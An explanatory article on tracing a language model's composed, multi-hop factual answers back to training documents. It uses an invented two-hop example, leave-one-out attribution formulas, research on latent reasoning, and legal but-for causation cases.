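# Facts a language model composes from several training documents, and why they have no single source

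## What is a composed fact, and what could its "source" mean?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues. It learns from a very large collection of training documents, such as web pages, encyclopedia articles and forum posts. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model on 365 million passages from the web, about 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

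After training, such a model may complete "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with "USA", which is called factual recall. Researchers usually write such a fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation and another entity, such as (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono) in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). Models recall only some facts. The largest model that Chang and colleagues trained, with 8 billion adjustable parameters, completed 32.4% of their factual prompts correctly.

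A composed fact is one that a language model can state although no training document states it, because it follows from facts in several documents. In the simplest pattern, given by Zhang and Chen (2026) in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, the mother of a is b and the birthplace of b is c, so the birthplace of the mother of a is c. Each component fact is a hop. The person or thing that links the hops, here b, is the bridge entity, which the question describes ("the mother of a") but doesn't name. If the model answers without first writing out who the mother is, the composition is latent. Models sometimes manage this, but they often fail even when they can recall both hops. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces this gap through the earlier literature.

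Research on training-data attribution estimates how training documents affected a given model output. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe the task as apportioning credit and blame for a model's behaviour among the training examples. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) named the task "fact tracing" for factual statements. Much of this work relies on what *LMD3* (2024) calls the "data attribution hypothesis", the belief that a specific behaviour traces back to a specific set of training examples, and that this set is small compared with the whole corpus. Asking for *the* source also assumes that the set has only one member, which is a strange assumption for a fact composed from several documents.

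### Ana Reyes's spouse

In an invented example, some web pages state that Ana Reyes is married to Tom Holt. Other pages, which never mention Ana Reyes, state that Tom Holt was born in Leeds. After a model trains on all of these pages, someone asks it which city Ana Reyes's spouse was born in, and it answers "Leeds". The marriage is one hop, the birthplace is the other, and Tom Holt is the bridge entity.

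To study this in the laboratory, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on hundreds of made-up triplets of the same form (Russ is married to Hay, Hay was born in Showing) and asked where Russ's spouse was born. They used fictional people because the model may have already read the finished answer for a real couple.

How much any one page matters depends on which other pages exist, so we use four versions of the example. Version I has one marriage page, a, and one birthplace page, b. Version II has two marriage pages, a₁ and a₂, and two birthplace pages, b₁ and b₂. Version III has one marriage page and nine birthplace pages, as might happen if Tom Holt were famous and his wife were not. Version IV adds a page, d, to version I, which states directly that Ana Reyes's spouse was born in Leeds.

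In versions II and III, several documents can each supply the same hop. This redundancy is common in real corpora. In the collection of Wikipedia sentences that Chang and colleagues used for some of their tests, each fact had an average of 2.5 supporting sentences, even though the collection covers only the opening summaries of articles.

Version IV adds page d for contrast. The fact is then no longer purely composed, and we can't tell from a correct answer whether the model combined a with b or remembered d. Balesni and colleagues warn that memorised answers can be mistaken for reasoning when nobody can search the whole training corpus for them.

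### The outcome function

To compare the versions, we need a number for every possible subset S of the documents, including subsets that nobody has trained on. The outcome function v(S) is the expected score on the question, over random seeds, of a model trained on S. To estimate it, we train several models from scratch on S, each with a different seed, and ask each one where Ana Reyes's spouse was born. We score 1 for "Leeds" and 0 for anything else, then average the scores. If four out of five models answer "Leeds", the estimate is 0.8.

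The seed fixes the random choices in training, chiefly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the documents. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that models with 1.3 billion parameters scored very differently on standard tests when only the starting values changed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that differently seeded models converge on the same predictions more reliably for common tokens and function words than for rare tokens and content words. The surname of an obscure person would be among the rare tokens.

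Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the average as F(S) = E[f(S, ξ) | S], where ξ stands for everything random in the training run. They also compared the variance that comes from the seed with the variance that comes from changing the training subset. The median ratio of the first to the second was 0.39 for the small language model GPT-2 and 3.43 for an image classifier, so differences between single retraining runs of the image classifier are mostly due to the seed. Averaging over five or more seeds is common practice.

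As *MAGIC* (2025) explains, an average over seeds describes what a new model would do if it were trained on different data, not what the particular model now answering questions would have done. Because v is such an average, it doesn't show where *this* model got "Leeds". The mean is enough for the running example, but *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies the whole spread of outputs over training runs, since a document can change that spread drastically without changing the mean.

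### Four formulas

Let each page's letter equal 1 if the page is in S and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that training is ideal, meaning that one page is enough to teach a hop, the model always combines the two hops if it has learned both, and it never guesses right otherwise.

In version I, v(S) = ab. The model answers correctly if it has both the marriage page and the birthplace page. If either is missing, the product is 0.

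In version II, v(S) = (a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂)(b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂). The first bracket equals 1 when at least one marriage page is present, because subtracting a₁a₂ stops two pages from counting as 2. The second bracket does the same for birthplace pages. The model therefore needs at least one of the two marriage pages and at least one of the two birthplace pages.

In version III, v(S) = a[1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)…(1 − b₉)]. Each (1 − b) is 1 when that page is missing and 0 when it is present, so the product is 1 only when all nine are missing. This means v(S) is 1 only when S contains the marriage page and at least one of the nine birthplace pages.

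In version IV, v(S) = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − ab), which expands to d + ab − abd. The model can answer if S contains either page d, which states the answer, or both pages a and b.

| Version | Pages | v(S) | Subsets of pages that give the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | a, b | ab | 1 of 4 |
| II | a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | (a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂)(b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂) | 9 of 16 |
| III | a, b₁ to b₉ | a[1 − (1 − b₁)…(1 − b₉)] | 511 of 1,024 |
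| IV | a, b, d | 1 − (1 − d)(1 − ab) | 5 of 8 |

Versions I to III follow one general rule. Each hop has a term equal to 1 minus the product of (1 − page) over the pages that supply it, and the full formula is the product of these terms. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) uses this product in general form and includes the version II formula as an illustration. Version IV doesn't follow the rule because page d adds a second route that bypasses both hops.

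Heidari and colleagues also measured such a function by training a separate small model on each of the 256 subsets of eight groups of training examples. A question needed three relations, and two groups could supply each relation, as in version II but with a third hop. The models wrote out the intermediate steps, so the composition was not latent. Each full set of measurements used one fixed seed, so the results are exact for that seed and are not averages.

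The assumption that one page teaches a hop overstates how easily models learn. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models training on natural text rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and that recall climbed between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. An easy fix is to treat each "page" as a group of pages large enough to teach its hop. Heidari and colleagues do much the same, using groups as their units, with 372 training examples for each relation a question needed.

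That repair does not cover every case. Nine passing mentions of a birthplace may together be barely enough for the model to learn it, which makes each one nearly necessary. Version III instead assumes that each of the nine pages would be enough on its own. We can't tell from the formulas which case applies to a real fact; that takes empirical evidence.

The formulas also leave out the rest of the corpus. The model learned English, what a spouse is, and that Leeds is a city from millions of other documents. Those documents stay in the training data throughout, and S ranges only over the pages in the example.

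### Every hop, but no particular page

Version I behaves as most people would expect a two-part explanation to behave. Take away either page and the answer goes.

If we remove a₁ in version II, the first bracket becomes 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, the second is still 1, and the model still answers "Leeds". The same happens if we remove only a₂, b₁ or b₂. But if we remove both marriage pages, the first bracket becomes 0 and the model no longer answers "Leeds". The answer therefore requires both the marriage hop and the birthplace hop, but no single page is necessary, because each hop requires only that at least one of its pages be present.

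In version III, the fact depends on the marriage page, but any eight of the nine birthplace pages could be removed without effect. In version IV, any single page could again be removed without losing the fact, this time because either page d or the pair a, b is enough.

### Three things people mean by "source"

The source of a claim can mean a page that states it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this corroborative attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A document counts if its content supports the output, whether or not the model trained on it. In version IV, page d qualifies. In versions I to III no page does, since a marriage page doesn't mention Leeds and a birthplace page doesn't mention Ana Reyes. One page of each kind, read together, would support the answer. Worledge and colleagues allow for this by splitting a sentence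 into clauses, each with its own supporting document, but a latent answer is the single word "Leeds", which can't be split this way. The reader has to work out that Tom Holt is the bridge before looking anything up.

An engineer is more likely to mean a page the answer depended on. Worledge and colleagues call this contributive attribution, and they define it by comparison with the same model trained without the document. Under one of their definitions, a page would count if removing it led the model to answer "somewhere in Yorkshire", because that no longer supports "Leeds". Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that influence has a definite value only once someone has fixed the behaviour of interest, the change to the training data and how the altered model is produced. In their experiments on a small image classifier, changing just one of these could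 reorder the most influential examples, even when they computed every quantity exactly. For Ana Reyes, the behaviour is the answer "Leeds", the change is leaving pages out, and the altered model is produced by training again from scratch.

The passages that state a fact can differ from those that most affect the model's output, even for facts with a single hop. Chang and colleagues compared BM25, an old keyword-matching search method, with TrackStar, their own method for finding influential passages. BM25 put a sentence that states the fact in its top ten for 77% of facts, TrackStar for 50%. But one extra training step on a passage that TrackStar picked raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90% on average, against 0.41% for BM25's picks and 0.52% for sentences already labelled as stating the fact. This is indirect evidence about dependence, because an extra step on a finished model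 is not the same as retraining without the passage. TrackStar's top passage for the Munich Symphony Orchestra being German was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace, Amsterdam, which seems to involve a hop from birthplace to language. In larger models, there was more overlap between the passages that state a fact and those that affect the output.

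A source could also mean a page that deserves a share of the credit. Worledge and colleagues mention paying people whose writing is used as training data. Suppose four people wrote the four pages of version II and there is one pound to divide among them for the answer. None of them can argue that the answer would have disappeared without their page, but paying nobody seems wrong too, because there would be no answer if all four pages were missing. Scoring the pages one at a time does not obviously help. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that ranking examples by separate scores ignores the interactions between them. Any rule for dividing the money also has to cover awkward cases, such as whether the lone marriage page in version III should earn more than any of the nine birthplace pages, and whether page d in version IV, which gives the whole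 answer in one sentence, should earn as much as a and b together.

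## Do language models really combine facts from separate documents?

The formulas for the four versions assume that a model combines the two hops whenever it has learned both. Real models do this much less reliably, although the best commercial ones can now answer some questions with four or five hops without writing out intermediate steps. Whether a model combines the hops depends on how it learned the facts and what else was in its training data, so the other training documents also matter when working out which ones caused the answer.

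### Two new facts, learned apart

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B, which means they took models that were already trained and trained them further on a small set of new text. The text covered 693 triplets like Russ, Hay and Showing, with 30 paraphrases of every question so that the models would learn the fact rather than one wording of it. For 450 triplets, the text also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models what such questions require. For the other 243, the text included only the single hops, in separate documents, and the researchers then asked the models the two-hop questions.

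The models recalled the individual facts perfectly, and they did well on questions that combined two facts when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer without doing so, accuracy stayed at chance. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct city was about as unlikely as a city taken from another question.

One possible reason is the order of the lookups. These models pass text through a stack of layers from bottom to top, so a model has to find the spouse in a lower layer than the spouse's birthplace. If training stored facts in layers at random, the order would be right about half the time and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the marriages into lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones. This didn't improve accuracy, and neither did rewarding the model during training for representing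 the bridge entity internally.

Llama 3 8B did better when the two facts shared a document during fine-tuning, or when both appeared in the prompt among facts about ten other triplets. The shared-document result is weaker evidence of combination than it looks because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a model can learn to link Russ directly to Showing if both names are in the same text. A page that says "Ana Reyes is married to Tom Holt, who was born in Leeds" would have much the same effect as page d in version IV.

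Results also changed when the model already knew one of the hops from pretraining, the first stage of training on a general corpus. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about invented people, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the facts from pretraining. Without written steps, it answered roughly 20% of the joined questions, about a third of what its recall of the pretraining facts would allow. Since Nadia Hassan-Virtanen doesn't exist, no document could have stated the answer, so latent composition across documents does sometimes happen.

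Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from the bridge entity's two roles. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce the name "Hay". To answer the two-hop question, it must use Hay as the starting point of another lookup, and the internal representation it learned for producing the name may not work for that.

For version I, the separate-document result means v(S) can be close to 0 even when S contains both a and b, so the formula ab is incomplete.

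### What the model has seen composed before

One candidate is text that already combines other facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, plus one friend and one enemy, so the models could be asked questions like "When was X's friend born?" Some of the people also appeared in text that combined these facts, while the rest, the held-out group, appeared only in plain biographies. Each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group, so no one in the held-out group linked two facts in the combined text.

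Without composed text, a model that recalled 97% of single facts answered about 1% of two-hop questions. The researchers then tried adding nine mixtures of extra text, eight of which included composed facts. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter. With the best mixture, two-hop accuracy on this quarter reached 76%. For held-out people, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% with every mixture, although the model trained on the best one still recalled 82% of their single facts. The models failed three-hop questions about both groups. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations tied to particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

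Part of the 76% may be recall of something the model had read in composed form. Composed text helped only when at least some of it left out the bridge, giving a fact about X's friend without naming the friend, and such a sentence is close to page d. The failure on held-out people is a firmer result because it doesn't have this problem.

Text that named the bridge and nothing else left accuracy at 2%. This seems to conflict with the finding by Balesni and colleagues that putting all three names in the same document helped. Their model was over sixty times larger and had already finished pretraining, but neither experiment shows which difference matters.

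*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* narrows down what kind of exposure is missing, using 2,000 abstract entities and 40,000 facts. A small model learned every fact singly, but 5% of the facts were never used in a two-hop training example. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact, which links the bridge to the answer, had been used in such examples, even if the first fact had not. When the second fact was one of the withheld 5%, accuracy stayed near chance. For Ana Reyes, this would mean that Tom Holt's birthplace must have been used in other two-hop examples during training, even though the marriage need not have been.

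The proposed explanation is that learning a fact directly doesn't train the model's upper layers to retrieve it. When a model learns that Tom Holt was born in Leeds, its lower layers find "Leeds" and its upper layers pass it on. In the two-hop question, the upper layers have to find the birthplace themselves from an internal representation of Tom Holt. A page saying that the goalkeeper of a village team was born in Leeds could train them to do this if Tom Holt is that goalkeeper, even though the page names neither him nor Ana.

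A looped model should need less of it, because the model sends text through the same layers twice and the second pass can reuse the layers that learned the fact. Looping raised accuracy to 97% when only the hop from the bridge entity was withheld, and to 84% when both hops were. However, Zhang and Chen found in November 2026 that a looped model failed to answer almost all questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop example.

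The two results may be compatible. The August experiment withheld single facts, on average one of each entity's twenty, so most bridges still appeared in composed examples through their other facts. Zhang and Chen kept the bridge out of composed examples entirely. They also trained their models to predict every token, as real language models do, whereas earlier controlled studies trained only on the answer. Their design passes the bridge to the second loop as an input word. Two of its three variants answered almost all questions when trained only on answers, but with training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell while the model still recalled both facts. A model can therefore compose an answer from the same documents partway through training but not at the end.

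### The same facts, written differently into the model

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, changed how training stores a fact. Shi taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters new facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan, then asked two-hop questions, such as who was the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, they correctly answered 30% of the 213 two-hop questions, compared with 51 to 54% for the same chains with their original facts.

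The wrong answer was often the bridge itself, in this case "Japan". In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) saw the same mistake in an older model, Llama 2 7B, which answered 42.4% of 568 selected questions about people with the bridge. A model that answers "Tom Holt" when asked for a city has plainly learned something from the marriage page, even though a score of 0 doesn't reflect it.

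Shi's remedy adds a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's internal state after a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, and e is the original model's state after reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence. The term pulls h and e together so that later layers receive the bridge in a form they can use. Another term keeps what the model has learned about other people's citizenships from changing. Accuracy rose to between 62% and 71% without any two-hop questions in training. On the test by Balesni and colleagues in which the model already knows one hop, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question names the real entity.

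The models already knew all of these bridge entities, so the method may not work for a chain in which Tom Holt is as new to the model as Ana Reyes. The method does show that v(S) depends on more than S. Two laboratories could train on identical pages and get different values because they used different losses.

### Size, wording and training mixture

In Shi's cleaner comparisons, doubling one model from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised its score with ordinary fine-tuning only from 30 to 38%. Using shared descriptions of the bridge across training sentences gave 36 or 37%, and adding practice questions that call for reasoning gave 27 to 34%. Karmim and colleagues found no benefit from size, and their model's score on held-out people stayed at 1% as it grew from 124 to 774 million parameters.

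*Physics of Language Models* reports that models have trouble combining facts even when the prompt contains all of them. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were given three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. They picked the right year about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Changing the wording made no difference. Llama 3 8B is the same size and had some success with facts in the prompt, so size doesn't explain the gap. Differences in training may explain it, and so may differences in the tests, since Balesni and colleagues were looking for accuracy above roughly zero.

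Large commercial models do much better. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts in 80% of the remaining cases when the entity linking them was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year.

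Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested whether models could answer questions built from unrelated facts without writing out a chain of thought (CoT). One example is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Nobody can switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, so Greenblatt counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated Gemini's score.

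In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared two OpenAI models on 24 home-made prompts. In one series, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the prompts described the city in more and more roundabout ways.

| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
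|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Through the longest river in Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Through the longest river in Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The decline with each added link is what we would expect if Astra really goes through the links. Subramani suspects that looping explains Astra's lead over Sol, but this is a guess, because the models differ in both training data and design, and outsiders can't separate the effects. When researchers changed one factor at a time, previous exposure to composed text and the way training stored the facts mattered a great deal, while model size and wording mattered little.

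### When the model writes out the steps

If the model writes "Ana Reyes is married to Tom Holt, and Tom Holt was born in Leeds", we can ask separately why it wrote "Tom Holt" and why it then wrote "Leeds". Provided that the model has no other route to the answer,

P(Leeds) = P(Tom Holt) × P(Leeds, given that the model has written Tom Holt).

In version II, the probability of writing "Tom Holt" is a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂, and the probability of then writing "Leeds" is b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂. These are the two brackets of the original formula. Because the steps are written out, we can measure each bracket separately instead of seeing only their product, as we do with a latent answer. We can also trace each step as if it were an ordinary one-hop fact.

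Even when the model writes out its steps, either marriage page is still enough for it to produce "Tom Holt". The final answer also still depends on both hops, because a model that can't name the husband can't go on to give his birthplace.

The method assumes that the model used the steps it wrote, and Balesni and colleagues cite several studies in which models didn't. There is little doubt that the models in their own experiment did, because the same models failed without the steps. A model like Astra might have answered "Leeds" without the steps, so it may not have used them. One way to check is to replace "Tom Holt" in the written reasoning with another person whose birthplace the model knows. If the model still answers "Leeds", it didn't use the written name to reach its answer.

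### Many weak hints

Some composed facts involve no hops. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between real cities and an unknown "City 50337". None of the statements named the city. Afterwards, the model could often identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. Each model trained on 25,225 statements about five hidden cities, or 5,045 per city.

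Putting up to 200 such statements in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them essentially failed. Treutlein and colleagues infer that the models worked out the city during training, rather than by recalling individual statements when questioned. The fine-tuned models were unreliable, especially when they were smaller or the patterns were more complicated, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

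Someone with a globe could usually locate the city from three exact distances, since each distance puts it on a circle. The models received noisy distances, and the researchers did not determine how few examples would have been enough. A set of documents can therefore imply a fact but be far too small to teach it to a model.

Another of their tasks leaves no such shortcut. The model was trained on single flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and had to state the bias. With 10 flips, the standard error of the observed share of heads is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14, which is too large to rule out a fair coin. With 100 flips, it is about 0.05. If 70 of the 100 are heads, deleting one of those heads changes the share from 0.700 to 0.697. The answer comes entirely from the flips, but each one barely changes it and a handful is not enough to establish it.

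*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with others in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain patterns in later examples. It applies the idea to earlier findings that models learn more from sources whose statements have proved reliable in training. If that is right, one page can affect what a model learns from another by making that page more credible. For example, an article that confirms a website's other claims could strengthen what the model learns from that website about Tom Holt, even if the article never mentions him.

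### Documents that teach a model to combine facts

Worked examples are a clearer case of text that matters without stating either of the facts being combined. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 1,024 facts about 32 invented people. Some documents stated a single fact, while others followed a chain of relations from person to person, writing out each step. Some facts appeared only in the single-fact documents, and each test question required at least one of these.

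Training on a mixture of single-fact documents and worked examples beats training on either kind alone in every setting tested. We would expect this if both are necessary, because the model can learn the withheld facts only from the single-fact documents and gets practice in following a chain only from the worked examples.

For a simplified model, Huang and colleagues derived the best weight to give single facts in training:

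β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q).

L is the number of steps in a chain, and q is the share of facts missing from the worked examples. With two steps and half the facts missing, z is 1 and β is 0.5. With four steps and the same share missing, z is 2 and β rises to about 0.58. Longer chains therefore need relatively more plain facts.

A similar pattern appears in mathematics. A model with 150 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, divided between general mathematical web pages and worked solutions. Its loss on school word problems was 1.785 with no worked solutions, 1.608 when they made up 20% of the tokens, and 7.513 when they made up all of them. The last figure partly reflects repetition, because training repeated the same small collection up to 36 times.

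Practice may have carried over to facts outside the worked examples because these models wrote out their steps. Balesni and colleagues saw the same contrast within one experiment. After practice on 450 triplets, models answered well about the other 243 when they wrote out their steps, but their latent answers, given without written steps, stayed at chance. Models seem able to learn written composition from examples about anyone, while latent composition, at least in small models, seems to need examples that involve the same people or facts.

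We can add this ingredient to version I by letting t equal 1 if the training data contain enough text that teaches the model to combine the hops, and 0 otherwise:

v(S) = abt

In version IV, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − d)(1 − abt). The d term is not multiplied by t, because a model that has read the answer on page d doesn't need to combine anything.

So far we could ignore t because the rest of the corpus stayed in place, which kept t at 1. Whether t counts as a cause depends on which documents we consider removing, and counting it changes how much credit a and b get. When the model writes out its reasoning, t may stand for millions of worked examples, none of which mentions Ana Reyes, Tom Holt or Leeds. If the model answers without writing out the steps, t may stand for a few pages about an unnamed goalkeeper.

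## What goes wrong when documents are removed one at a time?

The obvious way to check whether a model needed a page is to retrain it without that page and repeat the question. Courts have reasoned like this for more than a century. Under the but-for test, an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without that act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American criminal law and in tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries.

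The test is useful because it excludes conduct that made no difference. In *Doull v. Foster*, a 2021 Massachusetts malpractice case, the jury found that a nurse practitioner had negligently failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs, but that this failure had not caused the patient's later illness and death. Training documents need to be sorted in the same way, because a page can mention both Tom Holt and Leeds without having affected the model's answer.

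The numerical form of the test is the leave-one-out score. If N is the full set of documents, the score of document i is

v(N) − v(N without i).

### Scores for the four versions

| Version | Leave-one-out scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| I | a and b: 1 each | 2 |
| II | a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂: 0 each | 0 |
| III | a: 1; b₁ to b₉: 0 each | 1 |
| IV | a, b and d: 0 each | 0 |

In every version, removing all the pages loses exactly one answer, because v falls from 1 to 0. The scores add up to 1 only in version III, and that is a coincidence.

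We can see why from the general formula for versions I to III, in which v is a product with one term per hop. Removing a page changes only the term for its own hop, so its score is the product of the other hops' terms multiplied by (1 − page) for every other page that supplies the same hop. When all the pages are present, the other hops' terms equal 1, and the remaining factor is 1 if no other page supplies the hop and 0 otherwise. The scores therefore sum to the number of hops that depend on a single page, which is two in version I, none in version II and one in version III.

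### Too much credit and too little

Version I overcounts because both pages are necessary. *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility* (Edelman, 2015) discusses an Australian case with the same structure, in which a drunk, speeding driver hit a truck parked in the middle of a six-lane road at night. The crash would not have happened if either driver had not been negligent, so each was a but-for cause of the whole injury. The excess grows with the length of the chain. For a five-hop fact with one page per hop, the scores sum to 5. If a model can combine Ana's marriage with Tom's birthplace only because it also read the page about the unnamed goalkeeper, that page scores 1 too, and version I's scores sum to 3.

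Version II undercounts because each page has a substitute. A marriage page gets the same score as an unrelated page, such as a soup recipe, although the model needed at least one marriage page to answer.

Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, work out both failures for two polluters. In one of their examples, the harm equals total emissions squared. Firm A emits 15 units and firm B emits 25, so the harm is 40² = 1,600. Without A's emissions the harm would be 625, so A is the but-for cause of 975. Without B's it would be 225, so B is the but-for cause of 1,375. The two amounts add up to 2,350.

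In another example, either firm alone would kill 70 fish, and together they kill 100. Each is the but-for cause of only 30 deaths, so 40 deaths are attributed to neither firm. Lando and Schweizer prove that the harms attributed to each party add up to less than the total when each party adds less harm if the other is also acting, and to at least the total when each adds more.

The shortfall matters if money depends on it. Suppose that a fish is worth one unit and that preventing pollution costs each firm 49. Prevention by both firms would cost 98, less than the 100 units of fish they would otherwise kill, but a firm that owes only 30 while the other pollutes will keep polluting. Paying web publishers by leave-one-out score would create bad incentives too. Nobody earns anything in version II, but if a₂ disappeared, the score of a₁ would rise from 0 to 1, so the owner of one marriage page would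 profit from getting rid of the other.

A fact with a single hop usually has only the redundancy problem. A composed fact tends to have both problems, because pages for the same hop can replace one another, while the fact depends on every hop. Version III is the clearest case. Counting by hop gives a total of 2, one too many, because the marriage and the birthplace are both necessary. Counting by page brings the total back down to 1, because nine pages share the birthplace hop and so it adds nothing. The errors cancel, and the result looks like a proper division of credit in which the marriage page gets everything.

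When pages are less reliable, their scores can sum to too much instead of too little. Suppose that each page in version II teaches its hop with probability p, independently of the rest. Then the model answers correctly with probability v(N) = (2p − p²)², and each page scores p²(2 − p)(1 − p). If p is 0.9, the model answers correctly 98% of the time, but the four scores sum to only 0.36. If p is 0.5, it answers correctly 56% of the time, and the scores sum to 0.75, which is more than v(N).

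The scores can also change abruptly. If the model needs all nine passing mentions of Tom's birthplace to learn it, each mention scores 1 and so does the marriage page, for a total of 10. If there are ten mentions and any nine are enough, each mention's score drops to 0.

### What courts did when the test failed

The standard legal example of redundancy is two fires that merge and burn down a house. In *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.*, sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin. Either fire alone would have destroyed Kingston's property. Owen (1927) held the railway liable for the entire loss, because if each wrongdoer could blame the other's fire, both would escape liability. But he was willing to excuse a railway if lightning had started the other fire. The cause of the other fire makes no difference to how the property burned, so the ruling was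 at least partly about who ought to pay.

The Minnesota Supreme Court (1920) had been stricter in a similar case. It refused to excuse a railway merely because no one could be held responsible for the other fire, and it let stand an instruction that the railway was liable if its fire was a "material or substantial" element in the damage. The American Law Institute then put a "substantial factor" test into its influential summaries of tort law. The Massachusetts court dropped that test in *Doull v. Foster*, partly because it confused jurors and partly because it let them skip asking whether the conduct had made any difference. The court kept the but-for test and added a special instruction for cases like the two fires, which counts a cause if it was sufficient by itself.

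This exception helps little with composed facts. No page in version II is sufficient alone, because a marriage page is useless without a birthplace page. In version IV, the exception would apply to page d but not to pages a or b.

Hamblen and Leggatt (2021), in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd*, considered examples closer to version II. In one, 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough, so no one person's push is necessary or sufficient. They thought it absurd to conclude that nobody caused the bus to fall.

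The dispute was about insurance for businesses that had closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some policies covered losses from disease within 25 miles of the premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the cases inside that radius, which was probably true. The court still treated every case in the country as an equal cause of the restrictions. Hamblen and Leggatt tied this to what the insurers had agreed to cover, and said there is no general answer to whether one event among very many counts as a cause. The decision therefore supports counting a₁ as a cause for some purposes, but it gives no formula for doing so. Several philosophers and lawyers have proposed replacements for the but-for test under which a₁ has a causal role even when a₂ is present.

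Another response is to describe the effect more finely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the commentary to the American Model Penal Code compares the exact harm, including when and how it happened, with what would have happened otherwise. Two fires probably burn a house a little differently from one. Similarly, we could measure the probability that the model gives to "Leeds" instead of only whether it answers correctly. Removing a₁ might lower that probability slightly even though a₂ keeps the answer correct. But if we describe the effect finely enough, nearly everything, including the soup recipe, counts as a cause.

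### Measuring a very small difference

Researchers who measure leave-one-out scores on real models generally use a fine-grained outcome, such as the loss on a piece of text. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such an experiment with 1,024 training sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each lacked one sequence, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Scoring all 365 million passages in the corpus that Chang and colleagues used would take at least 365 million runs, so researchers often use influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a passage without retraining the model.

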